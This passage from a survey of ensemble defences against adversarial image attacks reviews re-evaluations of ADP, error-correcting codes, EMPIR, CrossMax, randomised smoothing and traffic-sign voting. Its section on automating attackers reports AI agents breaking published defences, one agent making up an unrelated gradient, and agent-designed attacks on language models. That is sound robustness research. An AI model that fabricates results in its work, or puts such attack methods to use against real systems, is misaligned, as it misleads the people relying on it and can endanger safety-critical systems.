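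Suppose two members each give "cat" a 95% probability for a picture of a cat. If one gives 4% to "dog" and 1% to "deer", and the other does the reverse, the squared volume is 0.78. If both give 4% to "dog" and 1% to "deer", it is zero. Training can therefore increase the reward without reducing accuracy. But the reward depends only on the members' outputs for the training images, and it does not directly limit how those outputs change when an attacker alters an image.

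Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy for ADP on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Three of their many attacks were close relatives of PGD and likely to fail together. Each of the three took ten steps of a tenth of the limit. A pixel that starts at one end of its permitted range needs twenty such steps to reach the other end, so an attack with a random start could easily run out of steps. That may explain why PGD did less damage than the same attack started from the clean image, which Tramèr and colleagues found odd. They also thought it unlikely that ADP could beat a leading adversarially trained model, as it had at a limit of 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%.

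They then improved the attack one step at a time, using the original code and weights:

| Attack on ADP, each row adding to the one above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As first reported | 48.4% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several repeats of the boundary attack | 0% |

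Brendel and Bethge's boundary attack works in the opposite direction from PGD, starting from a heavily perturbed image that the model already misclassifies and moving along the decision boundary towards the clean image. It succeeded on images where PGD had stalled, but PGD had already caused most of the misclassifications. None of the attacks in the first five rows exploits the fact that the target is an ensemble.

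### Error-correcting codes

In the second ensemble, from Verma and Swami (2019), each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict a different bit of it. One member might learn to separate cats, ships and lorries from everything else. The ensemble outputs the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits. If every pair of codewords differs in at least θ places, the ensemble can tolerate (θ − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down. For a 16-bit code with θ = 8, that is three wrong bits, so an attacker may need to fool only four of the sixteen members.

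Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, which would reduce any classifier to guessing, or 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took the decline in accuracy at larger limits as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further.

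The cause was numerical instability. The code squeezed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which compares the raw scores. Accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted a success at any step, not only on the final image.

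In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) argued that the idea had not been tested fairly, because Verma and Swami's members shared their early layers in groups of four to save computation, and so also shared features. Philippon and Gagné trained sixteen fully independent members and attacked them with 200 steps of PGD at 0.031, using several losses and removing operations that might mask gradients. The independent members kept 26.4% accuracy, compared with 7.1% when pairs of members shared layers and 1.4% when groups of four did. An ordinary ensemble of sixteen similar networks, each trained on all ten classes, fell to 0%. Since the number of networks was the same, the gain must have come from giving them different tasks. Doing so lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 85.8%. Longer codes did not help, even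 though they can correct more errors.

The 26.4% accuracy is probably too high. Philippon and Gagné do not report using random restarts or attacks aimed at each wrong class in turn, which had helped reduce the accuracy of Verma and Swami's ensemble from below 20% to below 5%. Accuracy under their PGD attack was also 41.1% until they kept the last successful perturbation instead of the final one. The attack had been finding adversarial examples and then moving away from them, which suggests that its loss did not reliably track misclassification. However, accuracy fell to about zero at a perturbation limit of 0.08, as it should without severe gradient masking. Some of the gain may well be real, but a stronger attack is needed to measure it.

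### Members with different precision

EMPIR, the third ensemble, takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers with different precision. One is an ordinary network, and the other two use 2-bit activations, one with 4-bit weights and the other with 2-bit weights. Low precision complicates gradient computation, because a small change to the input usually leaves a rounded value unchanged. The EMPIR paper accounted for this by using a smooth approximation to compute gradients, but it tested only standard attacks. It reported 13.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.1 after 40 iterations of PGD.

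Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 iterations of PGD on the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% with a perturbation limit of 0.031, less than a third of the limit in the original test. They had not expected such a simple loss to be enough, because two wrong votes decide the outcome and an attack on the average wastes effort on the third network. They had a better loss in reserve but did not need it.

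### Reweighting the members during the attack

Careful PGD is less effective against ensembles whose members are designed to have different gradients. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) identify two obstacles in *MORA*. A confident member's probabilities hardly change when its raw scores do, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the averaged probabilities. The members' gradients also partly cancel when they point in different directions.

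MORA changes each member's weight at every step of the attack. Let a member's margin be its raw score for the true class minus its highest score for any wrong class, so that a negative margin means the member is fooled. MORA weights a member by how much the ensemble's margin would change if that member's margin changed. For an ensemble of *M* members that averages probabilities, the weight is

$$w_m = \frac{1}{M}\, s_{\hat{y}}\left(1 + s_y - s_{\hat{y}}\right) \;\text{ if the margin is positive, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

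where *s_y* is the member's probability for the true class and *s_ŷ* its probability for the leading wrong class. A member that is 90% to 10% in favour of the true class gets a weight of 0.18/*M*. One that is wavering at 55% to 45% gets 0.495/*M*, nearly three times as much. Once a member is fooled, MORA stops spending effort on it. The attack adds the weighted raw scores to those of the whole ensemble and divides each set by its own margin, so that extreme scores can't flatten the gradient. It then takes PGD steps with momentum.

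Yu and colleagues tested four methods on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01. The initial scores below are the designers' own, except for TRS, which Yu and colleagues retrained because its weights were unavailable. The last column gives results for the version of MORA that also targets each wrong class.

| Method and number of members | Clean | Initial score | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 | 92.9% | 29.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
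| ADP, 8 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL, 3 | 89.4% | 19.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GAL, 8 | 92.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| TRS, 3 | 70.0% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| TRS, 8 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 92.0% | 47.4% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 91.7% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.6% |

MORA halved the apparent robustness of GAL with eight members. AutoAttack reduced it by ten points less, despite using more than three times as many iterations. The retrained TRS ensembles started with robustness far below the 50.5% that TRS's designers reported at the same limit, so they may not be faithful copies.

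The accuracy of DVERGE with eight members hardly fell, and it varied by no more than two points across the strongest attacks. Its robustness at this limit seems real, though DVERGE trains on adversarial examples. Yu and colleagues report that accuracy for most of the ensembles was at or near 0% by a limit of 0.02, which is still below the usual one.

The rule for combining the members mattered too. DVERGE with eight members kept 60.5% accuracy with averaged raw scores, 55.6% with averaged probabilities and 46.1% with voting. This is surprising because an attacker has to fool at least half the members to win a vote, but may need to fool only two of eight when the ensemble averages raw scores. Voting possibly did worse because it discards confidence. A member that the attack barely fools counts as much as one that is certain, so the attacker only has to push half the members just over their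 boundaries. With averaged raw scores, the unfooled members' certainty still counts against the attack. For a perception system that must combine several networks anyway, averaging raw scores adds no overhead. It is also easier to test, since ordinary PGD came within half a point of MORA on that version of the ensemble.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds an ensemble inside a single network. The model makes copies of a CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds noise, shifts each copy by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then scales the copies back up and stacks them into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. The idea comes from the human eye, which sees an object through constant small movements and varying blur.

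The ensemble's members are small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the network mistake a dog for a car, the intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog. To use this, they needed a rule for combining the layers that one badly fooled layer could not dominate. Their rule, CrossMax, borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It has three steps:

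1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the members, or the *k*-th highest score, and output the class with the largest result.

Suppose an attack on a picture of a dog has completely fooled one layer out of three:

| | Cat, raw | Dog, raw | Cat, after steps 1 and 2 | Dog, after steps 1 and 2 |
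|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A (fooled) | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Layer B | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Layer C | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Combined | mean 7 | mean 3 | median −3 | median 0 |

A plain average outputs "cat" because of layer A alone, but CrossMax outputs "dog".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes. Their model had no adversarial training, yet these scores rivalled or beat those of the best adversarially trained models. Attacks on it also produced recognisable pictures. For example, an image optimised towards "cat" began to look like a cat. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, so it seemed to show that the gradients were sound.

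In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that reduced the model's accuracy almost to zero. Fort could not reproduce the attack, and *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces the problem to an error in the attackers' code. The attack ran in up to twenty rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could grow to 160/255, over half the full brightness range. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days.

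They then joined forces with Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had been testing the defence separately, and published a corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The group trained models with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255, averaging over ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
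| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that uses a mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a hinge loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from leaving CrossMax out while computing the attack. With CrossMax in place, each class's result depends mainly on whichever layer holds the median or *k*-th place, and that layer changes as the attack progresses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this shifting as an advantage. It makes the gradient a poor guide, but adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them using the plain average. The recognisable pictures were also weak evidence, because an earlier defence called ME-Net had produced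 them too and proved only modestly robust.

An ordinary network scores close to zero at this limit, so the remaining 11% and 14% are real gains, though far below the 75% of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test of a stronger version that used all 54 layers. The other group could not check that version because its weights and training code were not public.

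Fort also disputes what should count as a successful attack. In a lecture he showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the model had labelled a road and a sea it had labelled a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong labels as the model. If a perturbation changes what a picture shows, it is unfair to count the new label as an error. But two images and a short list cannot show how often this happens. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so changed pictures could account for perhaps ten of the 78 points the model lost on that benchmark.

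### How randomness can defeat the standard test

AutoAttack includes Square Attack so that a model with masked gradients will still fail at least one part of the suite. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) discovered by accident that choosing randomly among several models can disable that safeguard, as they report in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*.

Researchers placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, for one epoch or less at a very low learning rate. The denoiser barely changed the images and every step was differentiable, yet gradient attacks almost stopped working. With a lightly adversarially trained classifier behind the denoiser, accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images was 92.4% after all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks at 8/255. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, then cut accuracy to 41.0%, revealing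 that the denoiser had masked the gradients.

Boytsov and colleagues next made an ensemble of three such models and had it choose among them at random for each query. Square Attack keeps a change if it lowers the model's score for the true class, but with this ensemble a lower score may come from the switch of model instead. The ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% under a version of AutoAttack that included EOT and Square Attack. It fell to 18.2% when they computed adversarial examples on the classifiers alone, ignoring the denoisers. A single model kept 15.2% under the same attack, so the ensemble added only 3 percentage points. In a similar ensemble of vision transformers without adversarial training, accuracy was 74% under AutoAttack and 1% when the attack bypassed the denoisers.

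Randomness does not always protect an ensemble from AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different architectures, with adversarial training but no denoisers. The weakest of these ensembles kept 64% accuracy under plain PGD but only 29% under AutoAttack with EOT. Its members, attacked one by one, averaged 30%. Choosing among them at random therefore made the ensemble's robustness harder to measure without making it more robust than its members.

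### Signs of a weak evaluation

Most of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed involve comparing attacks or changing the limit. In several cases here, the original results already showed these signs, including the 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. The re-evaluations add other signs that a reader can look for without running code.

- **The score is implausibly high.** A new design without adversarial training that matches the best adversarially trained models should prompt suspicion before admiration. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a claimed accuracy of over 75% on handwritten digits with 55 pixels altered, although altering 25 is enough to change people's own answers.
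- **The adaptive attack does little better than one that ignores the defence.** Mixup Inference averages a network's outputs over mixtures of the input with other images. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence and about 57% against an adaptive attack. That attack had averaged several finished perturbations, each the product of a failed attempt. When Tramèr and colleagues put the mixing inside the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.
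- **The attacks are numerous but alike, or they stop early.** The designers should show that accuracy has stopped falling as the number of steps grows. For ADP this took 250 steps, 25 times as many as in the first test.
- **The attack's loss does not track success.** If a higher loss doesn't bring the image closer to misclassification, even a perfect optimiser can fail. Keeping the best image found along the way, as Philippon and Gagné did, reveals part of the problem.
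- **The attack leaves out part of the defence, or includes a part that only gets in the way.** These faults call for opposite remedies. Mixup Inference fell when the attackers put the whole defence inside the attack, and "Ensemble everything everywhere" fell when they took CrossMax out. An evaluation should try both.

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct check that tests the attack itself. It retrains a model's final layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, then runs the attack. A sound attack should find one every time. The attack that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used succeeded in only 60% of cases, so this check would have revealed the problem before publication.

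After the error in their first version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and wrote a separate program to measure the perturbations and score the model. Without such a check, a faulty attack can make a sound defence look ineffective, just as easily as a weak attack can hide a defence's flaws.

### Automating the attacker

All this takes expert labour, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how far AI agents can do the job. It contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and it breaks the defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half the level on unaltered images.

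Their agent works through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step to check that the gradient is useful, and extend the attack to many steps. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first task for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It had trouble with the first task on some randomised defences because their outputs changed from run to run and it did not recognise that its code was already correct. In one case it made up a gradient unrelated to the defence. It never found a way to fix gradients that were misleading rather than missing. An attack on a randomised or gradient-masking ensemble has to overcome these same problems.

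The agents improved quickly. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the tidied-up ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invent better attack algorithms against language models than people had designed, and proposes agent-driven attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so it is reasonable to expect the designer of a new ensemble to run one.

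## Do ensembles add anything to adversarial training or certified defences?

Most ensembles that rely only on differences between their members have failed under careful attack, while adversarial training and certified defences have held up. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the output. An ensemble could still be worth the extra computation if it strengthened adversarial training or a certified defence. The evidence again comes from CIFAR and ImageNet, not driving tasks.

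### Training one model on attacks from several

"Ensemble adversarial training" originally meant using several models to attack a single model during its training, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) did in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Only that one model is deployed, which takes less computation than running several.

They wanted to fix a fault in a form of adversarial training that takes little compute because it uses one-step attacks similar to FGSM. A network can lower its loss under such training by becoming robust or merely by masking its gradients. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier trained this way, had masked its gradients. It misclassified 26.6% of images under the one-step attack, but 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step first.

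Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, because the network being trained can't weaken those attacks. For a larger classifier, the error rate under the worst of twenty transfer attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error rate on clean images rose by 0.4 points. Using three outside networks instead of two hardly helped. The benefit came mainly from computing attacks on outside networks, and the diversity of those networks mattered little. The method protects only against transfer attacks, since white-box attacks with more than one step, or with a random first step, did about as much damage as before.

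### Two networks, or one network twice the size?

The other approach is to run several adversarially trained networks and average their outputs. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared this with spending the same number of weights on one network. They also compared two ways of training the pair. In separate training, each network learns from attacks on itself. In joint training, the attack targets the averaged output, and both networks then learn to correct that average. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 500 steps of PGD left these accuracies:

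| Adversarially trained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 44% |
| One network with about twice the weights | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 52% |

Two ordinary networks without adversarial training fell to 2%. Separate training gained nothing over a single larger network, while joint training gained five points. But joint training treats the pair as one network with two branches, so the gain may come as much from the shape of the network as from ensembling. The members of a jointly trained ensemble of four reached only 49% to 79% on clean images when used alone, compared with 87.6% together. Grefenstette and colleagues also tried a learned gate, as in a mixture of experts, but it performed much like a plain average.

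The five-point lead may be overstated. A stronger attack, designed to avoid a possible source of gradient masking, lowered the score of the ensemble of four from 52% to 49.7%. Grefenstette and colleagues did not run this attack on the pair or on the larger single network.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, found no such advantage for joint training. Under 20 steps of PGD, five jointly trained ResNet-18s kept 51.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A single ResNet-18 kept about 51%, and a ResNet-152, with slightly more weights than the five together, kept 52.3%. Their own boosting method kept 54.4%. It trains the networks one after another, each on perturbations chosen to fool the ensemble of that network and the earlier ones.

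That is two points more than the ResNet-152, but the boosted networks also used a new loss function that added about 0.9 points on a single ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for the ensembles. A single-network method in the same paper scored 59% under PGD and 44% under AutoAttack, so a two-point lead under PGD is weak evidence that the ensembles are more robust.

Models of equal size can also differ in how much computation they use. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a network with 79 million weights beat an earlier record-holder with 267 million by one point, using the same amount of training computation. The earlier network was too large for its training budget. A larger single network can therefore lose to an ensemble because it wasn't trained for long enough. A fair test would choose the best size and training length for both the ensemble and the single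 network, and neither of these comparisons did that.

A larger single network does seem to match an ensemble on ordinary images and on non-adversarial images that differ from the training data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the benefits of ensembles with a larger network, and *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) found that the two perform roughly equally with the same number of weights.

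### A theory of why two networks might help

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, give a mathematical reason to expect ensembles to improve adversarial training. Adversarial training makes a network's output change more slowly as the image changes, which makes it harder for the network to separate two similar images from different classes, called an ambiguous pair. According to their theorem, an ensemble of two networks has a lower expected error on such pairs than a single network, whether the ensemble averages the two outputs or takes the higher score for each class.

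The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one image of the pair correctly with a high score and misclassifies the other with a lower score. Suppose one network scores a picture of a cat 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", while the other scores it 0.4 and 0.55. The averages are 0.6 and 0.325, so the ensemble outputs the more confident network's correct answer.

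The theorem explains why averaging can correct mistakes on a fixed set of difficult images, but it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the perturbation that does most damage to the average. It also applies only to two fully connected networks, which are simpler than the networks used for vision, and it compares them with one network of the same kind instead of one twice as large.

Deng and Mu built a training method, iGAT, on the theory. It computes adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and gives each example to one member to learn from, favouring members that already do relatively well on it. With eight members, the best one receives the example about half the time, the second-best a quarter of the time, and so on. A penalty also lowers the most confident wrong score from any member whenever the ensemble is wrong. They added iGAT to four existing methods, using eight ResNet-20s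 (small networks with 20 layers) and averaging the outputs. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 changed as follows:

| Original method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, which diversifies wrong answers | 35.5% → 40.4% | 17.4% → 17.9% |
| DVERGE, which diversifies weaknesses | 39.2% → 39.5% | 17.3% → 18.6% |
| CLDL, which diversifies predictions and gradients | 37.0% → 37.1% | 15.5% → 14.4% |
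| SoE, which relies on the most confident member | 32.7% → 34.5% | 15.9% → 16.2% |

Only ADP on CIFAR-10 gained more than two percentage points. The abstract's "up to 17%" improvement is relative and refers to ADP's rise from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD. The comparison has no single-network baseline, so the results can't show whether eight networks are better than one.

### Newer methods, and the weakest member

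Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, report higher scores with fewer networks. When they train one of the three networks, they give extra weight to images on which the other two disagree, because the network being trained will cast the deciding vote. The weight grows exponentially with the disagreement. If one of those two gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the weight is about 55 times what it would be if they agreed.

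Three ResNet-20s trained in this way kept 51.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.72% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. A fourth network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to about 53%. Most of the robustness came from ordinary joint attacks during training, which alone gave 56.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 59.3% for the full method. Weighting by disagreement accounted for less than one point of that 2.9-point difference. Strengthening the weighting raised accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues did not train one network as large as the whole ensemble for comparison.

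Their results for older methods show how much adversarial training matters. Three networks trained with both ADP and adversarial training kept 36.05% accuracy at a limit of 0.031, while the original ADP, which did not use adversarial training, fell to 0% at a third of that limit.

Another idea is to pair a robust network with an ordinary one, to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested a pair that ranked second under AutoAttack on the RobustBench leaderboard but did significantly worse under black-box attacks than models ranked below it. The paper's hypothesis is that transfer attacks fool the ordinary half of the pair because attackers usually compute them on ordinary networks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the least robust image encoder limited the robustness of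 a system that combined several. By contrast, Grefenstette and colleagues' ensemble of four was more robust than its best member, at 49.7% compared with 43.9%, although its members had learned to work together.

### Randomised smoothing

The case for ensembles is clearer in certified defences. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common class. A small perturbation moves the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. Let *p*_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class under noise, and *p*_B an upper bound for the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 norm below *R* can then change the output:

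$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Setting *p*_B to its highest possible value, 1 − *p*_A, simplifies the formula to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). With σ = 0.5 and *p*_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including white-box attacks not yet invented.

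Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, average the raw scores of several networks before taking the vote. Networks trained from different random starts respond somewhat differently to the same noise, so part of the fluctuation cancels out. If ζ is the correlation between the networks' responses, *k* networks reduce the variance of the lead that the winning class has over another class to this fraction of its original value:

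$$\frac{\sigma^2(k)}{\sigma^2(1)} = \frac{1 + \zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

With ζ = 0.5 and ten networks, the fraction is 0.55. If there are two classes and the lead is normally distributed, the standard deviation falls to 0.74 of its original value, *p*_A rises from 0.90 to about 0.96, and the radius grows from 0.64 to 0.86. Each additional network helps less, because the fraction can't fall below ζ. The argument for averaging works here because the noise is random and an attacker can't choose it, even though they can search for a perturbation that fools all the networks at once.

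Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with at least a given radius. Horváth and colleagues compared one ResNet-110 with ten on CIFAR-10, at σ = 0.5:

| How the networks were trained | Radius 0.5, one → ten | Radius 1.0, one → ten |
|---|---|---|
| On noisy images | 42.2% → 49.8% | 22.0% → 29.8% |
| Also rewarded for consistent answers under noise | 48.8% → 49.4% | 36.0% → 38.6% |
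| With adversarial training under noise | 46.0% → 45.8% | 37.2% → 38.8% |

The gains shrink as the training improves. Each figure comes from 500 images, so one percentage point is five images. On ImageNet, ensembling three ResNet-50s trained for consistency raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 35.0% to 37.2%.

These ensembles also did well against single networks that were larger or used the same amount of computation. Three ResNet-20s trained on noisy images beat a ResNet-110, though together they had less than half as many weights. With consistency training, five ResNet-20s beat it with 79% as many. For the same total number of forward passes, an ensemble also beat a single network that classified more noisy copies of each image, at most of the radii. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) puts several classifiers on one shared network to reduce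 computation. It also describes a concurrent study by Yang and others that improved certified robustness with ensembles.

Averaging doesn't help every kind of certificate. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019), which bounds the networks' outputs with linear functions, warns that equal weights cannot guarantee an improvement when there are few models. The results in *CEAR* (2026), a certified ensemble, are hard to interpret. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the ensemble and 96.6% against a single smoothed network, but they targeted one member of the ensemble at a time, so the comparison is between a transfer attack on the ensemble and a direct attack on the single network.

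### What a certificate covers on the road

Horváth and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, or about a million forward passes for an ensemble of ten networks. By stopping early on easy images, they cut the number of copies by a factor of up to 55, but only by about six at a radius of 1.5. A manufacturer could certify test images in advance, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so the car would still have to classify many noisy copies of every frame. The noise also lowers accuracy. An ensemble of ten networks trained on noisy images classified only 69% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after smoothing.

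A single network can provide a certificate with much less computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs, so its scores can change no more than the image does. One forward pass gives a certificate that is guaranteed to be correct, whereas each of Horváth and colleagues' certificates has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type at a radius of 1.

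Both methods certify small L2 perturbations, but attacks on cars can be larger. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each. This gives an L2 norm of 1.73, which exceeds the radius of 0.64 in the example. A patch that covers 5% of a 224×224 image and changes the values there by 0.5 on average has a norm of at least 43. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying a radius of 43 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 11. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make any picture unrecognisable.

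The certified radius is often also too small to cover faint perturbations of the whole image. Changing every value of a 224×224 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a norm of about 12, while the largest radius that Horváth and colleagues report for ImageNet is 3.5. Researchers have extended smoothing to object detection and segmentation, but that doesn't make the radius larger. Horváth and colleagues say their results do not yet extend to realistic perturbations, and warn that someone could use such certificates to persuade regulators that a system is safe against real-world attacks.

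## What do fixed ensembles and mixtures of experts gain on driving tasks?

Most of the attacks that exposed weak ensembles were tested on small images of animals and vehicles. Researchers have built ensembles for reading traffic signs, detecting objects and segmenting road scenes, but have usually tested them less severely. Some researchers attacked only one member of the ensemble, so their scores measure resistance to transfer attacks rather than to white-box attacks on the whole ensemble.

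### Voting on traffic signs

Engineers of safety-critical software sometimes write several independent versions of a program and take a vote among them, so that a bug in one version does little harm. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, apply this N-version approach to AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, three image classifiers with different designs. They trained all three on GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

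Their voting rule gives more weight to networks whose mistakes are less dangerous. They scored every possible confusion between two signs as 0 (harmless), 1 (minor) or 10 (a possible cause of a serious accident, such as reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 km/h). Let *S*ᵢⱼ be the score for labelling sign *i* as sign *j*, and let *P*ᵢⱼ be the share of test images on which network *m* makes that mistake. The network's risk and its weight in the vote are

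$$\text{risk}_m = \sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}\, P_{ij}^{(m)}, \qquad w_m = \frac{1/\text{risk}_m}{\sum_n 1/\text{risk}_n}$$

EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. The system multiplies each network's class probabilities by its weight, adds the results for each class and outputs the class with the highest total.

Suppose AlexNet and VGG16 both classify a stop sign as an 80 km/h limit, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, while EfficientNetB0 gives "stop" a probability of 0.7. If these are the only two classes, "stop" wins by 0.53 to 0.47, whereas a majority vote or a plain average would output "80 km/h".

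The severity scores are debatable. They rate reading a stop sign as "go right" as harmless, though the car might not stop.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on 6,315 images using ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Severe errors are those with a score of 10.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Severe errors under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
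| AlexNet | 94.3% | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 61.7% | 338 |
| Plain average of probabilities | 98.3% | 61.9% | 66 |
| Safety-weighted average | 98.4% | 62.2% | 48 |

The ensemble gains 15 points over AlexNet, the weakest network and the paper's chosen baseline, but 5.4 points over the best single network. The fall in severe errors from 118 to 48 looks more useful, though a plain average achieves most of it. Majority voting made almost three times as many severe errors as EfficientNetB0 alone, probably because the system used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed.

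Even these gains may come from an uneven test. Gao and colleagues report no attack on the vote itself, and they do not say which network they used to compute the adversarial examples for the ensemble. Their results suggest that the ensemble and the single networks were tested on different images. They also tried a weighted vote in which each network votes only for its top class. EfficientNetB0 has more than half the weight, so it should decide every vote, and on clean images the weighted vote's results match its own exactly. The results should also match under PGD if the images were the same, but the weighted vote scored 60.7% and EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.5%.

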